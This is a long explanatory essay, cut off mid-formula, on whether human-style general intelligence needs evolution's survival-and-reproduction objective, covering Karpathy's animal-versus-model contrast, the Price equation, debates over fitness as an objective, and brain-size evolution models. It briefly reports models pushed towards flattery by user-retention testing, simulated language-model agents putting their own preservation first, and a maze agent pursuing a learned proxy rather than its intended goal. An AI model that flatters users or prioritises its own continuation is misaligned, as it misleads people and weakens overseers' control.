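# Does machine intelligence need evolution's objective? Survival, reproduction and the training of general AI

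## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Natural selection produced every mind that anyone could study before the computer age, and it did so by favouring organisms that survived and reproduced. Developers build today's most capable AI systems, large language models, by training a neural network to predict text and then to earn rewards on tasks that people set. Some writers conclude from this difference that human general intelligence will be uniquely hard to reproduce in machine learning. Others reply that a system can acquire broad abilities even if its training objective doesn't specify them.

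Andrej Karpathy drew the contrast in *The space of minds* in November 2025. He co-founded OpenAI, ran AI at Tesla and, according to The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth*, has worked on pre-training research at Anthropic since May 2026. He describes animal intelligence as a point, or a small cloud, in a large space of possible intelligences, and lists the pressures that shaped it. Animals have to keep a body alive in a dangerous physical world. Selection gave them drives for power, status and reproduction, and built-in responses such as fear and disgust. Because they live socially, much of the brain's effort goes into working out what others think and managing alliances. They also explore, through curiosity and play.

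His list for language models looks quite different. Most of the training signal comes from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning on sets of problems then teaches the model to guess what task it faces and collect the reward. Companies also test versions on large numbers of users and keep those that bring people back each day, which pushes models towards flattery. Last, a model's abilities are uneven, with strengths and gaps that depend on the details of its training data and tasks.

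Karpathy links the unevenness to the consequences of failure. He argues that animals face more pressure towards general ability because they must handle many tasks and rivals that adapt against them, in settings where "failing at any task means death". A language model faces no comparable consequence when it miscounts the letter r in "strawberry" (his example).

Taken literally, the phrase is too strong, because an animal can be bad at many things and still raise more young than its neighbours. It also conflates the variety of the tasks with the severity of the penalty, and what later happened with the strawberry example suggests that variety matters more. According to Karpathy's *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), developers had patched that error by April 2026, but leading models might still advise a user who wants to wash a car to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. His explanation is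 about training coverage and does not involve death. He says models do well where a computer can check the answer and where laboratories have chosen to train them.

### How selection and training work

Natural selection occurs when individuals vary, some of the variation passes to offspring, and some of that inherited variation affects how many offspring individuals have. *Fitness* is the expected reproductive success of an organism or a heritable variant, usually relative to others in the population. Suppose one microbe in a thousand carries a variant that leaves 5% more descendants per generation than the rest. After 100 generations the variant makes up about 12% of the population, and after 200 about 95%, though no microbe aimed at this and nothing in the environment tracked the result. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) argues that organisms that hold together persist while the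 others dissolve, and that selection does this without optimising a reward or minimising a loss.

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers cut a huge body of human text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program scores it on the one that did. The total is the *training loss*, the number that gradient descent lowers when it adjusts the parameters:

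L = −Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens)

The sum is over all the tokens in the text. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.25 adds 2 bits, and a token it predicted with certainty adds none. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, makes all those changes together, and repeats the process on new text. In evolution, by contrast, mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, and selection acts on the results only afterwards, through reproduction.

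This first and longest stage, mostly next-token prediction on human text, is called *pretraining*. Fine-tuning continues the same sort of adjustment on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In *reinforcement learning*, the model learns by trial and error. It attempts a task, a human or an automatic check assigns a reward, and the update makes the actions that led to reward more likely.

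### Objectives and learned mechanisms

An *objective* is the quantity by which a process of training or selection favours some variants over others. In this broad sense, fitness, training loss and reward are all objectives. A *learned mechanism* is what the process produces inside the system, and it may not resemble the objective at all. Selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, and it gave people hunger, a fear of heights and a taste for sugar, none of which requires thinking about descendants. A couple who use contraception act on desires that selection produced while preventing the reproduction that it favoured.

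A language model's objective is easy to write down, but its mechanism is poorly understood. The computer scientist David Bau, speaking in Mounk's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, describes training as strengthening a network's connections when it gets answers right and weakening them when it gets answers wrong, billions of times. He says that how the trained network then does its tasks is one of the mysteries of AI.

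A mechanism can also favour survival when the objective that produced it has no term for survival. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports on language-model agents in a simulated world with energy sources, where the researchers gave them no explicit objective of surviving. All the models behaved in recognisably survival-oriented ways, though some put their own preservation first, others gave up resources for the group, and others favoured reproduction to their own detriment. The paper attributes this to the survival reasoning that fills human writing, which models absorb by learning to predict it. A more modest reading is that the set-up resembled many stories and games in human text, and the agents played the expected part. On either reading, the behaviour most likely came from text written by people whom natural selection had shaped.

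### General intelligence and its human version

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected expert definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) places this among the definitions closest to consensus. In the formal version, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each of the agent's actions, and the agent's goal is to collect reward.

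One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change the guess. A player who could adjust like this across many different games would have *general intelligence*, the ability to learn and achieve many kinds of goals in many settings, including new ones.

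This definition does not cover how a system came about. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) emphasizes the pressures that shape living things, such as scarce resources, a changing environment, and the need to cooperate and compete, but accepts that defining intelligence as flexible problem-solving does not exclude artificial systems in advance. Reproductive success would also be a poor measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter remark that if the number of offspring were the measure, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

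*Human-style general intelligence* is a narrower term. It means general intelligence with the human profile of abilities, which includes social and physical skill, learning from little data, and learning throughout life. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which reaches comparable results, and notes that a system could have either without the other.

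In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to measure how far AI models are from a human profile of abilities. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score models on ten equally weighted abilities taken from a psychological theory of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The scores predate the models of 2026, and the test omits motor skill, which a full account of the human profile would have to include.

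Some researchers doubt that humans have general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that evolution made people specialists in the tasks needed to survive in the physical world. People find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers, and even Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, is bad at chess by a computer's standard. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) likewise describes human competence as an adaptation to a narrow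 range of ecological and cultural tasks.

Much of the dispute over whether human intelligence is general is about how wide a range of abilities the word requires, and people who can learn plumbing, law or Mandarin are general enough for most purposes. But the dispute still matters for arguments from evolution, because the more specialized the human mind seems, the less it supports the claim that selection for survival rewards general ability.

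### The argument in numbered form

"Uniquely hard" has at least three readings. It can mean impossible, so that no amount of training on present objectives would ever produce human-style general intelligence. It can mean impractical, so that the training would work but would take more computation, data or time than anyone could supply. Or it can mean that machine learning is likely to produce a different kind of mind, perhaps a very able one, without the human profile. The AI researcher Jakub Pachocki's phrase "alien mind" has this third sense. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that he uses it for an intelligence that comes from a process fundamentally unlike biological cognition and that exceeds humans on some dimensions while being merely different on others. The third reading predicts machines that are broadly capable but have an unusual mix of abilities. A machine with the full human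 profile would refute the claim of impossibility.

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection, which favours survival and reproduction, produced the only human-style general intelligence known.
2. Developers train machine-learning systems on other objectives, chiefly text prediction and task reward.
3. Something about selection for survival and reproduction was necessary for that intelligence, and training on those other objectives cannot supply it, or cannot supply it at a feasible cost.
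4. Therefore human-style general intelligence is uniquely hard to reproduce in machine learning.

Both sides accept premise 1. Premise 2 needs a small qualification, because companies drop models that are unreliable or that users dislike, and Karpathy himself calls this "commercial evolution". But this is competition for customers and doesn't depend on reproduction. The argument rests mainly on premise 3. A single success shows that selection was sufficient to produce intelligence in the circumstances of life on Earth, but not which of selection's many features were needed. The "different kind of mind" reading requires only the weaker claim that objectives influence the profile of the resulting mind. Versions of the argument differ on what the "something" is.

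The *breadth claim* is that only pressure to survive in a varied and hostile world selects for general ability. Karpathy's inference is weaker. He says that animals face more of this pressure, but does not claim that only this pressure could produce general ability. Pressure to survive is not enough by itself, as the bacteria show. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that general intelligence is an adaptation to rapid change, social competition and unpredictable resources, and is wasteful in stable surroundings. If so, the breadth claim depends on the variety of the world in which selection took place, and its defenders must explain why developers could not put comparable variety into training.

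The *goals claim* is that intelligence requires a system to have its own goals, and that living things have them while trained models do not. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is a prominent advocate of the view that intelligence needs goals. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence partly supports the goals claim, because it also depends on a goal. But in their framework the goal comes from outside as a reward signal, so the definition does not require a system to generate its own.

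The *search claim* is that evolution reached general intelligence only through a search too large for machine learning to repeat. Karpathy's reply to Sutton gives it some support. As Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the exchange in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy said that animals do not develop from raw experience alone but also rely on an evolutionary outer loop, the generations of selection that equipped them before birth. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) adds that the two searches differ in character as well as size, because minimising a loss makes models more alike over time and limits the variation that evolution depends on.

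How much the search claim matters depends on which biological process training resembles. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope contrasts evolution with the learning an animal does within its lifetime, and he considers the rise of human abilities through evolution a bad analogy for the rise of AI abilities through training. If training is more like lifetime learning, developers don't need to rerun evolution, but they do need a substitute for what an animal inherits, and human text is the obvious candidate.

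The main reply to the argument is that an objective can produce abilities it doesn't specify, whenever they help a system score well on it. Predicting human text or completing varied tasks requires a great many abilities. The evidence is that current language models do far more than is specified in their training loss.

This denies premise 3. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on Astral Codex Ten, is a popular statement of it. It counts most directly against the breadth claim. Someone who holds the goals claim can concede that the system has every ability claimed for it and still say that it wants nothing. Someone who holds the search claim can say that the models got the results of evolution's search from the people who wrote the text.

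Karpathy himself concludes only that the two kinds of mind differ, and he does not argue that machines cannot be general. He thinks the difference in objective matters more than those in hardware and learning algorithm because it governs what each kind of mind becomes in the long run. He sees language models as a first contact with non-animal intelligence, and thinks people who picture them as animals will predict their behavior badly. In an October 2025 interview excerpted in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025), he estimated that it would take about a decade to work through the deficits that keep AI agents from doing an employee's job, including their inability to keep learning. He also thought developers could and should make the models somewhat more animal-like over time. When an interviewer asked him in April 2026 what the contrast with animals changes in practice,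 he called it "a little philosophical" and said he had no list of ways it would make a system better.

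## Is reproductive fitness an objective in the way a training loss is?

Fitness and training loss are both objectives in the broad sense, but they work differently enough that the phrase "evolution's objective" can mislead. Writing natural selection as an update rule, like those used in machine learning, makes the differences easier to see.

### Selection as an update rule

George Price, working in London on the evolution of behaviour towards relatives, derived an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

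Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, such as its height, and z̄ is the population average. An individual's fitness, w, is the number of offspring it actually leaves, rather than the expected number used in the usual definition, and w̄ is the population average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the selection term, and it measures how far fitness and the trait rise and fall together. It is positive if taller individuals leave more offspring and zero if height makes no difference.

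The other term covers transmission. Δz is the difference between a parent's trait value and the average among its offspring, which mutation can cause. E averages over all parents, and w gives more weight to parents with more offspring. Dividing by w̄ makes fitness relative, so doubling every individual's number of offspring wouldn't change the result.

Suppose half of a population carries a variant that gives 1% more offspring. Set z to 1 for carriers and 0 for the rest, so that its average, z̄, is the variant's frequency. Fitness is 1.01 for carriers and 1.00 for the others, and the average is 1.005. The covariance between fitness and z is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025, and dividing by the average fitness gives 0.00249. If all offspring inherit their parent's version, the transmission term is zero and the frequency rises from 0.5 to about 0.5025. If mutation removes the variant from one in a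 thousand of the carriers' offspring, the transmission term is about −0.0005 and the frequency rises only to 0.5020.

The factor 0.5 × 0.5 measures the variation in the population. When only 1% are carriers, the same advantage adds about 0.0001 in a generation, and when everyone is a carrier it adds nothing. Selection can only change the proportions of what already exists. *Price's equation made clear* cautions that although every kind of selection can be expressed as a covariance, some covariances are not cases of selection.

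The equation's form also applies outside biology. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, rewrites the selection term as a slope multiplied by a rescaling. The slope is how steeply fitness rises with each trait, and the rescaling is how much the population varies in each direction. Gradient descent also moves parameters along a slope. Adam, a widely used refinement of it, rescales the slope using the history of recent steps and adds momentum. Frank states that this is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It shows that selection and training are the same kind of process at a very abstract level, but the argument about intelligence depends on how good the slope information is, how often it arrives and what it changes, which the shared structure leaves open.

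### Five differences

Engineers write a training loss in code before training starts, so a developer can compute the loss of any model on any text, even a model that nobody will use. Nobody wrote down fitness. Biologists calculate it by counting descendants, and an organism has a fitness only in a particular place and among particular competitors.

Those surroundings change. Birds in England ate dark peppered moths more often than pale ones until industrial soot blackened the trees. The advantage then reversed, and reversed again when the air cleared. Rivals can also change which traits are favoured, without any outside event. Some bacteria make a toxin along with its antidote, and they spread by killing undefended neighbours. Once they are common, there are no undefended neighbours left to kill, so bacteria that make only the antidote grow faster. When the toxin has gone, making the antidote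 uses energy for no benefit, so undefended bacteria take over and making the toxin becomes an advantage again.

Evolution cannot be raising some fixed quantity at every step of this cycle, because that quantity would be higher at the end than at the start, and the bacteria are back where they began. The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher proved that selection raises average fitness in a limited sense. *The Price Equation Program* shows that the change in fitness passed on by selection equals the heritable variance in fitness. In the worked example, average fitness rises by about 0.000025, which is also the variance. But this is only selection's contribution, and changes in the surroundings or in rivals can cancel it. A pretraining loss on a fixed body of text, by contrast, is a fixed function of the parameters, so training can be pictured as a descent.

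Fitness is also relative. If a genotype that leaves four surviving offspring starts in equal numbers with one that leaves three, it makes up almost 90% of the population after seven generations. Against a rival that leaves five, the same genotype would decline. Selection can even make a whole population worse off. If some bushes evolve trunks, they can shade their neighbours to death and take over. But trunks use energy that could have gone into fruit, so once every bush has become a tree, they all produce fewer offspring than the bushes did. By contrast, a language model that lowers its loss has become better at prediction, however other models perform.

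Pretraining scores a model at every token, whereas an organism's reproductive success is a single total for everything it did in its life. Gradient descent uses those scores to change the parameters that store the model's knowledge. Selection instead changes the frequency of genomes, each of which builds a brain that then does its own learning.

### The dispute over calling fitness an objective

Kaj Sotala argues on the forum LessWrong that evolution doesn't optimise for fitness, and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait. His example is a breeder who likes pale moths. One gene controls the colour, and its pale version starts at a frequency of 0.6 among 100 moths. The breeder allows all the pale moths, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones to breed, which raises the pale version's frequency to 0.675. If each breeding moth passes on 100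 copies of the gene, the pale version's fitness is 45, the average number of copies each pale copy leaves, and the dark version's is 32.5.

Those numbers are fitnesses. The breeder's aim was paleness, though, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimising for fitness. Whatever anyone selects for ends up with the higher fitness by definition, and the arithmetic is the same if birds do the choosing. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) takes a similar view from within biology. It compares four definitions of fitness and argues that each can measure the intensity of selection, which would explain why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

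Several critics replied that the two descriptions are compatible, since selection favours thick fur in the cold, thin fur in the heat, and fitness in both. One critic argued that gradient descent is about as local as "whatever traits are spreading now", because each step lowers the loss on the current batch of data. Another said that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, might learn a tactic that wins early in training and drop it once its opponents can defend against it. Sotala answered that AlphaGo's reward always favours winning, whereas selection on the bacteria favours making the toxin at some times and not making it at others.

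I don't need that answer to succeed for the contrast to stand.

A Go program's win rate depends on its opponents, much as a bacterium's fitness depends on its neighbours, so training by self-play resembles natural selection in this respect. Training to predict a fixed body of text does not, because the loss doesn't depend on any competitor. This difference therefore exists among training objectives as well as between evolution and machine learning.

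Biologists have their own version of the dispute about *inclusive fitness*, which counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own, weighted by relatedness (one-half for a full sibling, one-eighth for a cousin). Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, argued explicitly for a belief common among biologists who study whole organisms, that selection tends to produce organisms that act as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness. He separates this from the claim that the population moves towards higher values of some fixed mathematical function, so the bacterial cycle doesn't refute his argument. But an organism's inclusive fitness can depend on events in earlier generations, which it can't control. Unless selection is weak, this makes it hard to treat each individual as a maximiser.

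In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes between treating an evolved organism as an agent with a goal and treating natural selection itself as such an agent. He is more sympathetic to the first. The matter is still open, and in *Fitness as the organismal performance measure guiding adaptive evolution*, Fromhage, Jennions and colleagues (2024) describe the question of in what sense, if any, selection cumulatively improves the design of organisms as a long-standing problem.

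Sotala's critics are right that fitness meets the broad definition of an objective, but his point still matters for the argument about intelligence. If fitness summarises many separate pressures, then "survival and reproduction" is not a single ingredient that machine learning lacks. Anyone who thinks human intelligence needed evolution's objective has to say which of the pressures produced that intelligence, and developers could then try to apply those pressures without reproduction.

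### Organisms execute adaptations

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. A fitness maximiser would estimate how each option would affect its reproduction and pick the best, whereas an adaptation executor responds to cues in ways that helped its ancestors reproduce. A gazelle that sees fresh grass near a lion feels both hunger and fear and acts on the stronger feeling, so its brain doesn't need to estimate how many offspring each choice would produce.

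*Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagines real fitness maximisers. They would eat because they had reasoned that reproduction requires food, and they would give up sweets as soon as sweets began to harm their reproduction. People don't behave this way. One of Sotala's critics pointed out that a man could have hundreds of children through sperm banks with little effort, yet hardly anyone tries. Sotala replied that there were no sperm banks when human desires evolved, so selection never favoured wanting to use them. The two were arguing about whether this counts as a failure of evolution, but Tooby and Cosmides's account predicts the behaviour.

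Yudkowsky argues that selection did not produce fitness maximisers because a sufficiently powerful reasoner is hard to build. Quintin Pope's explanation is instead that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so they did not vary in how much they cared about it. Without that variation, the selection term for this trait in the Price equation is zero. Timing is also a problem, since an animal's grandchildren arrive too late for it to learn from their number what to eat.

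In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that received no rewards from their world, which contained food, obstacles and carnivores. Each creature inherited two neural networks: an action network, which chose its movements, and an evaluation network, which judged how good its situation was. During its life, a creature learned to reach situations that its evaluation network rated highly, so one with a bad evaluation network could get steadily better at running towards carnivores. Selection acted on the inherited networks, and over generations it could favour evaluations that made learning useful.

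Trained systems can show the same gap between objective and mechanism. Researchers trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In both animals and trained systems, behavior depends on which mechanisms the objective happened to reward.

### Is a training run like evolution or like a lifetime?

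Pope's wider case against the evolution analogy is that evolution shapes a person's thinking only indirectly, whereas gradient descent adjusts a model's thinking directly, as learning within a lifetime does. Evolution optimises genomes, and a genome specifies the learning process that then shapes the person's thinking. A genome also has very few adjustable parts compared with a brain or a large neural network.

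Pope was asking how a system's values relate to the process that formed it. He argued that human learning is the better source of evidence, because there are billions of human lives to learn from but only one evolution of humans, and because researchers can observe and experiment on learning today. He put roughly 60% of the weight on human learning and 4% on evolution, though he later shifted towards results from machine learning itself. A commenter objected that a snake with human-level intelligence, raised among people, would still not turn out like a person. Pope agreed that the genome matters, because it sets the reward circuitry that steers learning. This concession is important here because a lifetime of learning starts with equipment that evolution provided.

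Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says where machines would get that equipment. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the genome to the code that engineers write for training, lifetime learning to the training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained model. Evolution has no counterpart in this scheme, since engineers do its job. He expects them to keep doing it, for a few reasons:

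- Engineers have not copied evolution's search before. People who wanted machines with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics, then built and tested designs.
- Learning algorithms suit human design, because they rest on fairly simple principles and are expensive to run. Automated search suits things like image recognition, which are cheap to run and too complicated to write by hand.
- An outer search that had to wait months for each learner to grow up would get very little information on any human timescale.
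- A learning algorithm found by blind search would probably run slowly. A network that had to sort a list by multiplying matrices would be far less efficient than ordinary sorting code.

Byrnes was writing when GPT-3 was a leading language model. He doubted that its successors would reach general intelligence, because they could not keep extending their knowledge without further training. That forecast is separate from his point about design. Engineers did write the learning algorithms behind today's language models, and a search over parameters then produced the models' abilities. But his argument doesn't show that engineers will find a learner with all the strengths of the human one. A defender of the search claim can say that designing the learner was the hardest part of evolution's work, and that it might be hard for human designers too.

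### How much information does each signal carry?

*Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) describes natural selection as an algorithm for accumulating information. In organisms that reproduce by cloning, if a share f of the offspring survives to breed and the survivors breed equally, selection adds at most log₂(1/f) bits per generation. That is 1 bit if half survive and about 10 bits if one in a thousand does. The real figure is lower because survival depends largely on luck. In the worked example, the variant would need about 460 generations to go from half the population to 99%, a gain of about 0.9 bits.

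Sex raises the limit by combining useful variants from different lineages. In an idealised model, the physicist David MacKay found that sex could make the gain in information per generation grow with the square root of the genome's size. For 100 million positions under selection, that would be on the order of 10,000 bits.

Pretraining gets a signal of that size from about 3,300 tokens, the length of a magazine article, if the model's average loss is 3 bits per token and the signal is 10,000 bits. This comparison somewhat overstates pretraining's advantage, because part of the loss reflects choices by the writer that no model could predict, and the model doesn't retain all of the rest. Even after a large correction, the difference in rate is enormous.

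Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward is much closer to selection. Each result carries at most 1 bit, and it carries that much only when passing and failing are equally likely. When a model succeeds 1% of the time, the average is 0.08 bits per attempt, even if the attempt took thousands of tokens. Developers can make up for this with more attempts or more frequent rewards. Byrnes notes that the training of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, drew on many gigabytes of information. Language models also start reinforcement learning with abilities from pretraining, so they don't have to learn everything from the sparse signal.

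The genome's size limits how much evolution can pass on. The human genome has about 3 billion positions, each with four possible letters, so it holds 2 bits per position, or about 750 megabytes. Byrnes's essay compares this with the more than 100 trillion synapses in the neocortex. At even one bit per synapse, the neocortex would hold over 16,000 times as much as the genome. He concedes that the number of synapses is a poor measure of stored information, but still concludes that people must learn nearly all their knowledge after conception. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. It limits inherited knowledge far more than inherited design, since 750 megabytes is more than enough for a sophisticated learning algorithm and a large set of drives.

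### Which differences help machine learning, and which hurt it?

Machine learning has faster feedback and more direct updates than evolution, and what it learns is easier to copy. A child has to learn language from the beginning, but developers can start a new training run from the parameters of an old one. A loss that doesn't depend on rivals also avoids contests like the one between the trees, in which much of the effort cancels out. These advantages weaken the crude version of the search claim, that developers must repeat a search as large as evolution's, which tested vast numbers of organisms in parallel.

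Other differences put machine learning at a disadvantage. Fitness depends on everything that affects the number of descendants, including things nobody would think to measure, while a training loss reflects only what its data and checks cover. Evolving rivals also keep making an organism's problem harder, a pressure that is missing when a model trains on a fixed body of text. Self-play can reproduce that pressure in a game, where the rules determine who won, but much of what people do has no such rule. Developers also have to design the learner and its rewards, whereas animals inherit theirs.

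The advantage in feedback is largest where a written record lets the training program score every step, and smallest where success shows only at the end of a long effort, such as raising a child or running a company for ten years. In those cases, a machine that learns from its own results would get about as little information from each attempt as selection gets from one organism's life.

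## Does selection for survival and reproduction tend to produce general intelligence?

Every living lineage descends from ancestors that all reproduced, so every lineage has passed the test that, according to the breadth claim, produces general ability. Few evolved flexible problem-solving, and only one evolved human-style general intelligence. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, points out that most organisms do well without any brain. Clams and octopuses are both molluscs, and selection has acted on their lineages for equally long, yet octopuses can learn to open jars while clams have no heads. An objective that all these lineages share cannot explain why they differ so much.

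The breadth claim is more plausible as a claim about surroundings. Karpathy, for example, stresses varied tasks and adapting rivals. There is some evidence from nature about which surroundings favour general ability, but simulations provide more because researchers can change the surroundings while keeping the objective the same.

### General ability in other animals

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists identified general intelligence from this pattern. A single number for each person, called *g*, accounts for about 40% of the variation in scores across many different tests. Researchers have since given sets of tests to animals, and *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of a *g* factor in non-human primates, mice, dogs and some birds. In the mouse studies, according to *A Modular Mind?*,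 the factor accounted for 23–44% of the variation.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, call the existence of general intelligence a major evolutionary puzzle. Selection favours solutions to particular problems, such as remembering where food is, so one might expect animals to have a collection of specialised abilities. They judge the results from rodents and primates to be consistent with general intelligence, but warn that researchers still have to test whether the statistical factor *g* reflects general intelligence.

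Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reject that reading in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*. They argue that *g* is a statistical abstraction that justifies no conclusions about how minds evolved. A *g* factor can appear in mice that have no general ability if some are less afraid of unfamiliar equipment and so do better on every test. The breadth claim is also about how capable a species is, whereas *g* only describes how its members differ. If all members of a species were equally good at every sort of problem, there would be no differences for *g* to summarise.

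The abilities of particular species are better evidence. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, chimpanzees fish for termites with stems, and some octopuses carry coconut shells to hide in later. The last common ancestor of humans and crows lived more than 300 million years ago, and the ancestor that both share with octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago. Carl Shulman, who has written on what evolution implies for AI, describes this older ancestor in a set of slides as flatworm-like. Flexible problem-solving therefore evolved separately in at least three groups of its descendants. *“Birdbrains” should not be ignored in studying the evolution of g* (2017) criticizes Burkart's review for leaning heavily on mammals. Birds and octopuses matter more for the breadth claim because their abilities evolved separately from those of mammals.

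Most octopus species live alone and die within a year or two, so an animal doesn't need a complex society or a long childhood to become a flexible problem-solver. The cognitive buffer hypothesis can account for octopuses. It holds that selection favours general ability because it helps animals cope with new or unpredictable conditions. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* offers some evidence from the wild of a link between mental ability and survival, although one species cannot show how common that link is.

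These cases support a modest version of the breadth claim. Selection has produced flexible problem-solving more than once, starting from simple nervous systems, but only in a tiny minority of the animal lineages that have faced predators, rivals and changing conditions.

### What a brain costs

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, which helps explain why so few lineages have much of it. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) uses a maintenance energy of 313 megajoules per kilogram per year for the human brain and 30 for most other body tissue. At those rates, a 51 kg woman with a 1.3 kg brain would use about 21% of her maintenance energy on her brain, which makes up 2.5% of her mass.

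A large brain also puts children at a disadvantage. The brain stops growing by about the age of ten, long before the body does, and McElreath describes a proposal that this early investment delays the body's growth. Children therefore stay small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer than young apes do. Selection favours a larger brain only if the extra ability leads to more offspring than the animal would have had by using the same energy for growth or reproduction, which evidently isn't the case in most ways of life.

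If intelligence is rare in nature because it seldom brings in enough food to make up for the energy it uses, then its rarity is little evidence of how hard it would be for engineers to build. Developers have to pay for computation, but unlike evolving organisms, they can choose to spend money on ability for its own sake.

### Why human brains grew

Human brains tripled in size over about four million years. Researchers have proposed three main kinds of explanation:

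- Ecological explanations emphasise problems such as finding and processing food.
- Social explanations emphasise cooperation, manipulation and alliances. Rivals who become cleverer make each other's problems harder, which could lead to an arms race.
- Cultural explanations emphasise learning from other people, especially when a group has built up more knowledge than one person could discover.

Most tests of these ideas have looked for correlations across species, for example between brain size and diet or social group size. These correlations don't show what caused what. Large groups might favour large brains, or large brains might make large groups possible.

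González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, used a mathematical model to investigate causes. At every age, each simulated female divides her energy between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain lets her learn and remember skills, which help her get energy to spend on growth or offspring. She faces a mixture of four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, and with a partner against another pair. The researchers entered measurements of how much energy the brain and body need, varied the mixture of challenges, and calculated what pattern of growth would evolve.

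The mixture that best matched modern humans was 60% individual challenges against nature, 30% cooperative challenges against nature and 10% competition between groups, with no competition between individuals. It produced an adult brain of 1.28 kg, compared with an observed average of 1.31 kg for women. In the reconstruction, individual challenges against nature increased brain size and social challenges reduced it.

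Cooperation had this effect because an individual could rely on her partner's skills and put less energy into her own brain. Competition failed because each gain in skill brings in less energy when everyone becomes more skilled, whereas a hard-shelled nut doesn't become harder to crack when an animal learns to crack it. In some runs, clever rivals made energy so hard to get that selection favoured early reproduction over growing a brain. In others, competition between individuals produced large brains, but on bodies smaller than ours.

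This result goes against part of Karpathy's argument, since he stresses rivals that adapt to each other as a source of general ability. The conflict is only partial, because the model includes competition over energy but leaves out much of social life, including courtship, reputation and managing long alliances.

Human-sized brains also evolved only when the energy gains from further learning shrank slowly, although the gains shrank in every version of the model. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have kept them from shrinking quickly, because someone surrounded by skilled people always has something useful left to learn. But as McElreath notes, the model doesn't simulate culture, so the connection remains speculative. He adds that the model covers only humans and has no clear bearing on intelligence in other species.

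The model in González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, has 26 parameters, twelve of which are estimates from data. The researchers found the mixture of challenges by searching for the values that best reproduced adult brain and body size, and they adjusted several other parameters by hand so that growth during childhood roughly fitted the data. A model with that much freedom could probably match adult brain and body size even if it had some of the causes wrong. A more impressive result is that the model reproduces the adult sizes of six human species when the researchers change only the mixture and the learning curve.

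### Brain growth as a by-product

The 2018 model calculated the endpoint of evolution, and González-Forero's 2024 version also models the path to it. In the 2024 model, adult brain size increases from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg, starting from ancestors with brains and bodies roughly the size of those of australopithecines, the small-brained relatives of early humans.

In this model, survival doesn't vary, and a female's fertility depends directly only on how many mature egg-bearing follicles she has. Brain size can still evolve if it is genetically correlated with the number of follicles:

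change in brain size at age a = ι × Σ L(a, j) × s(j)

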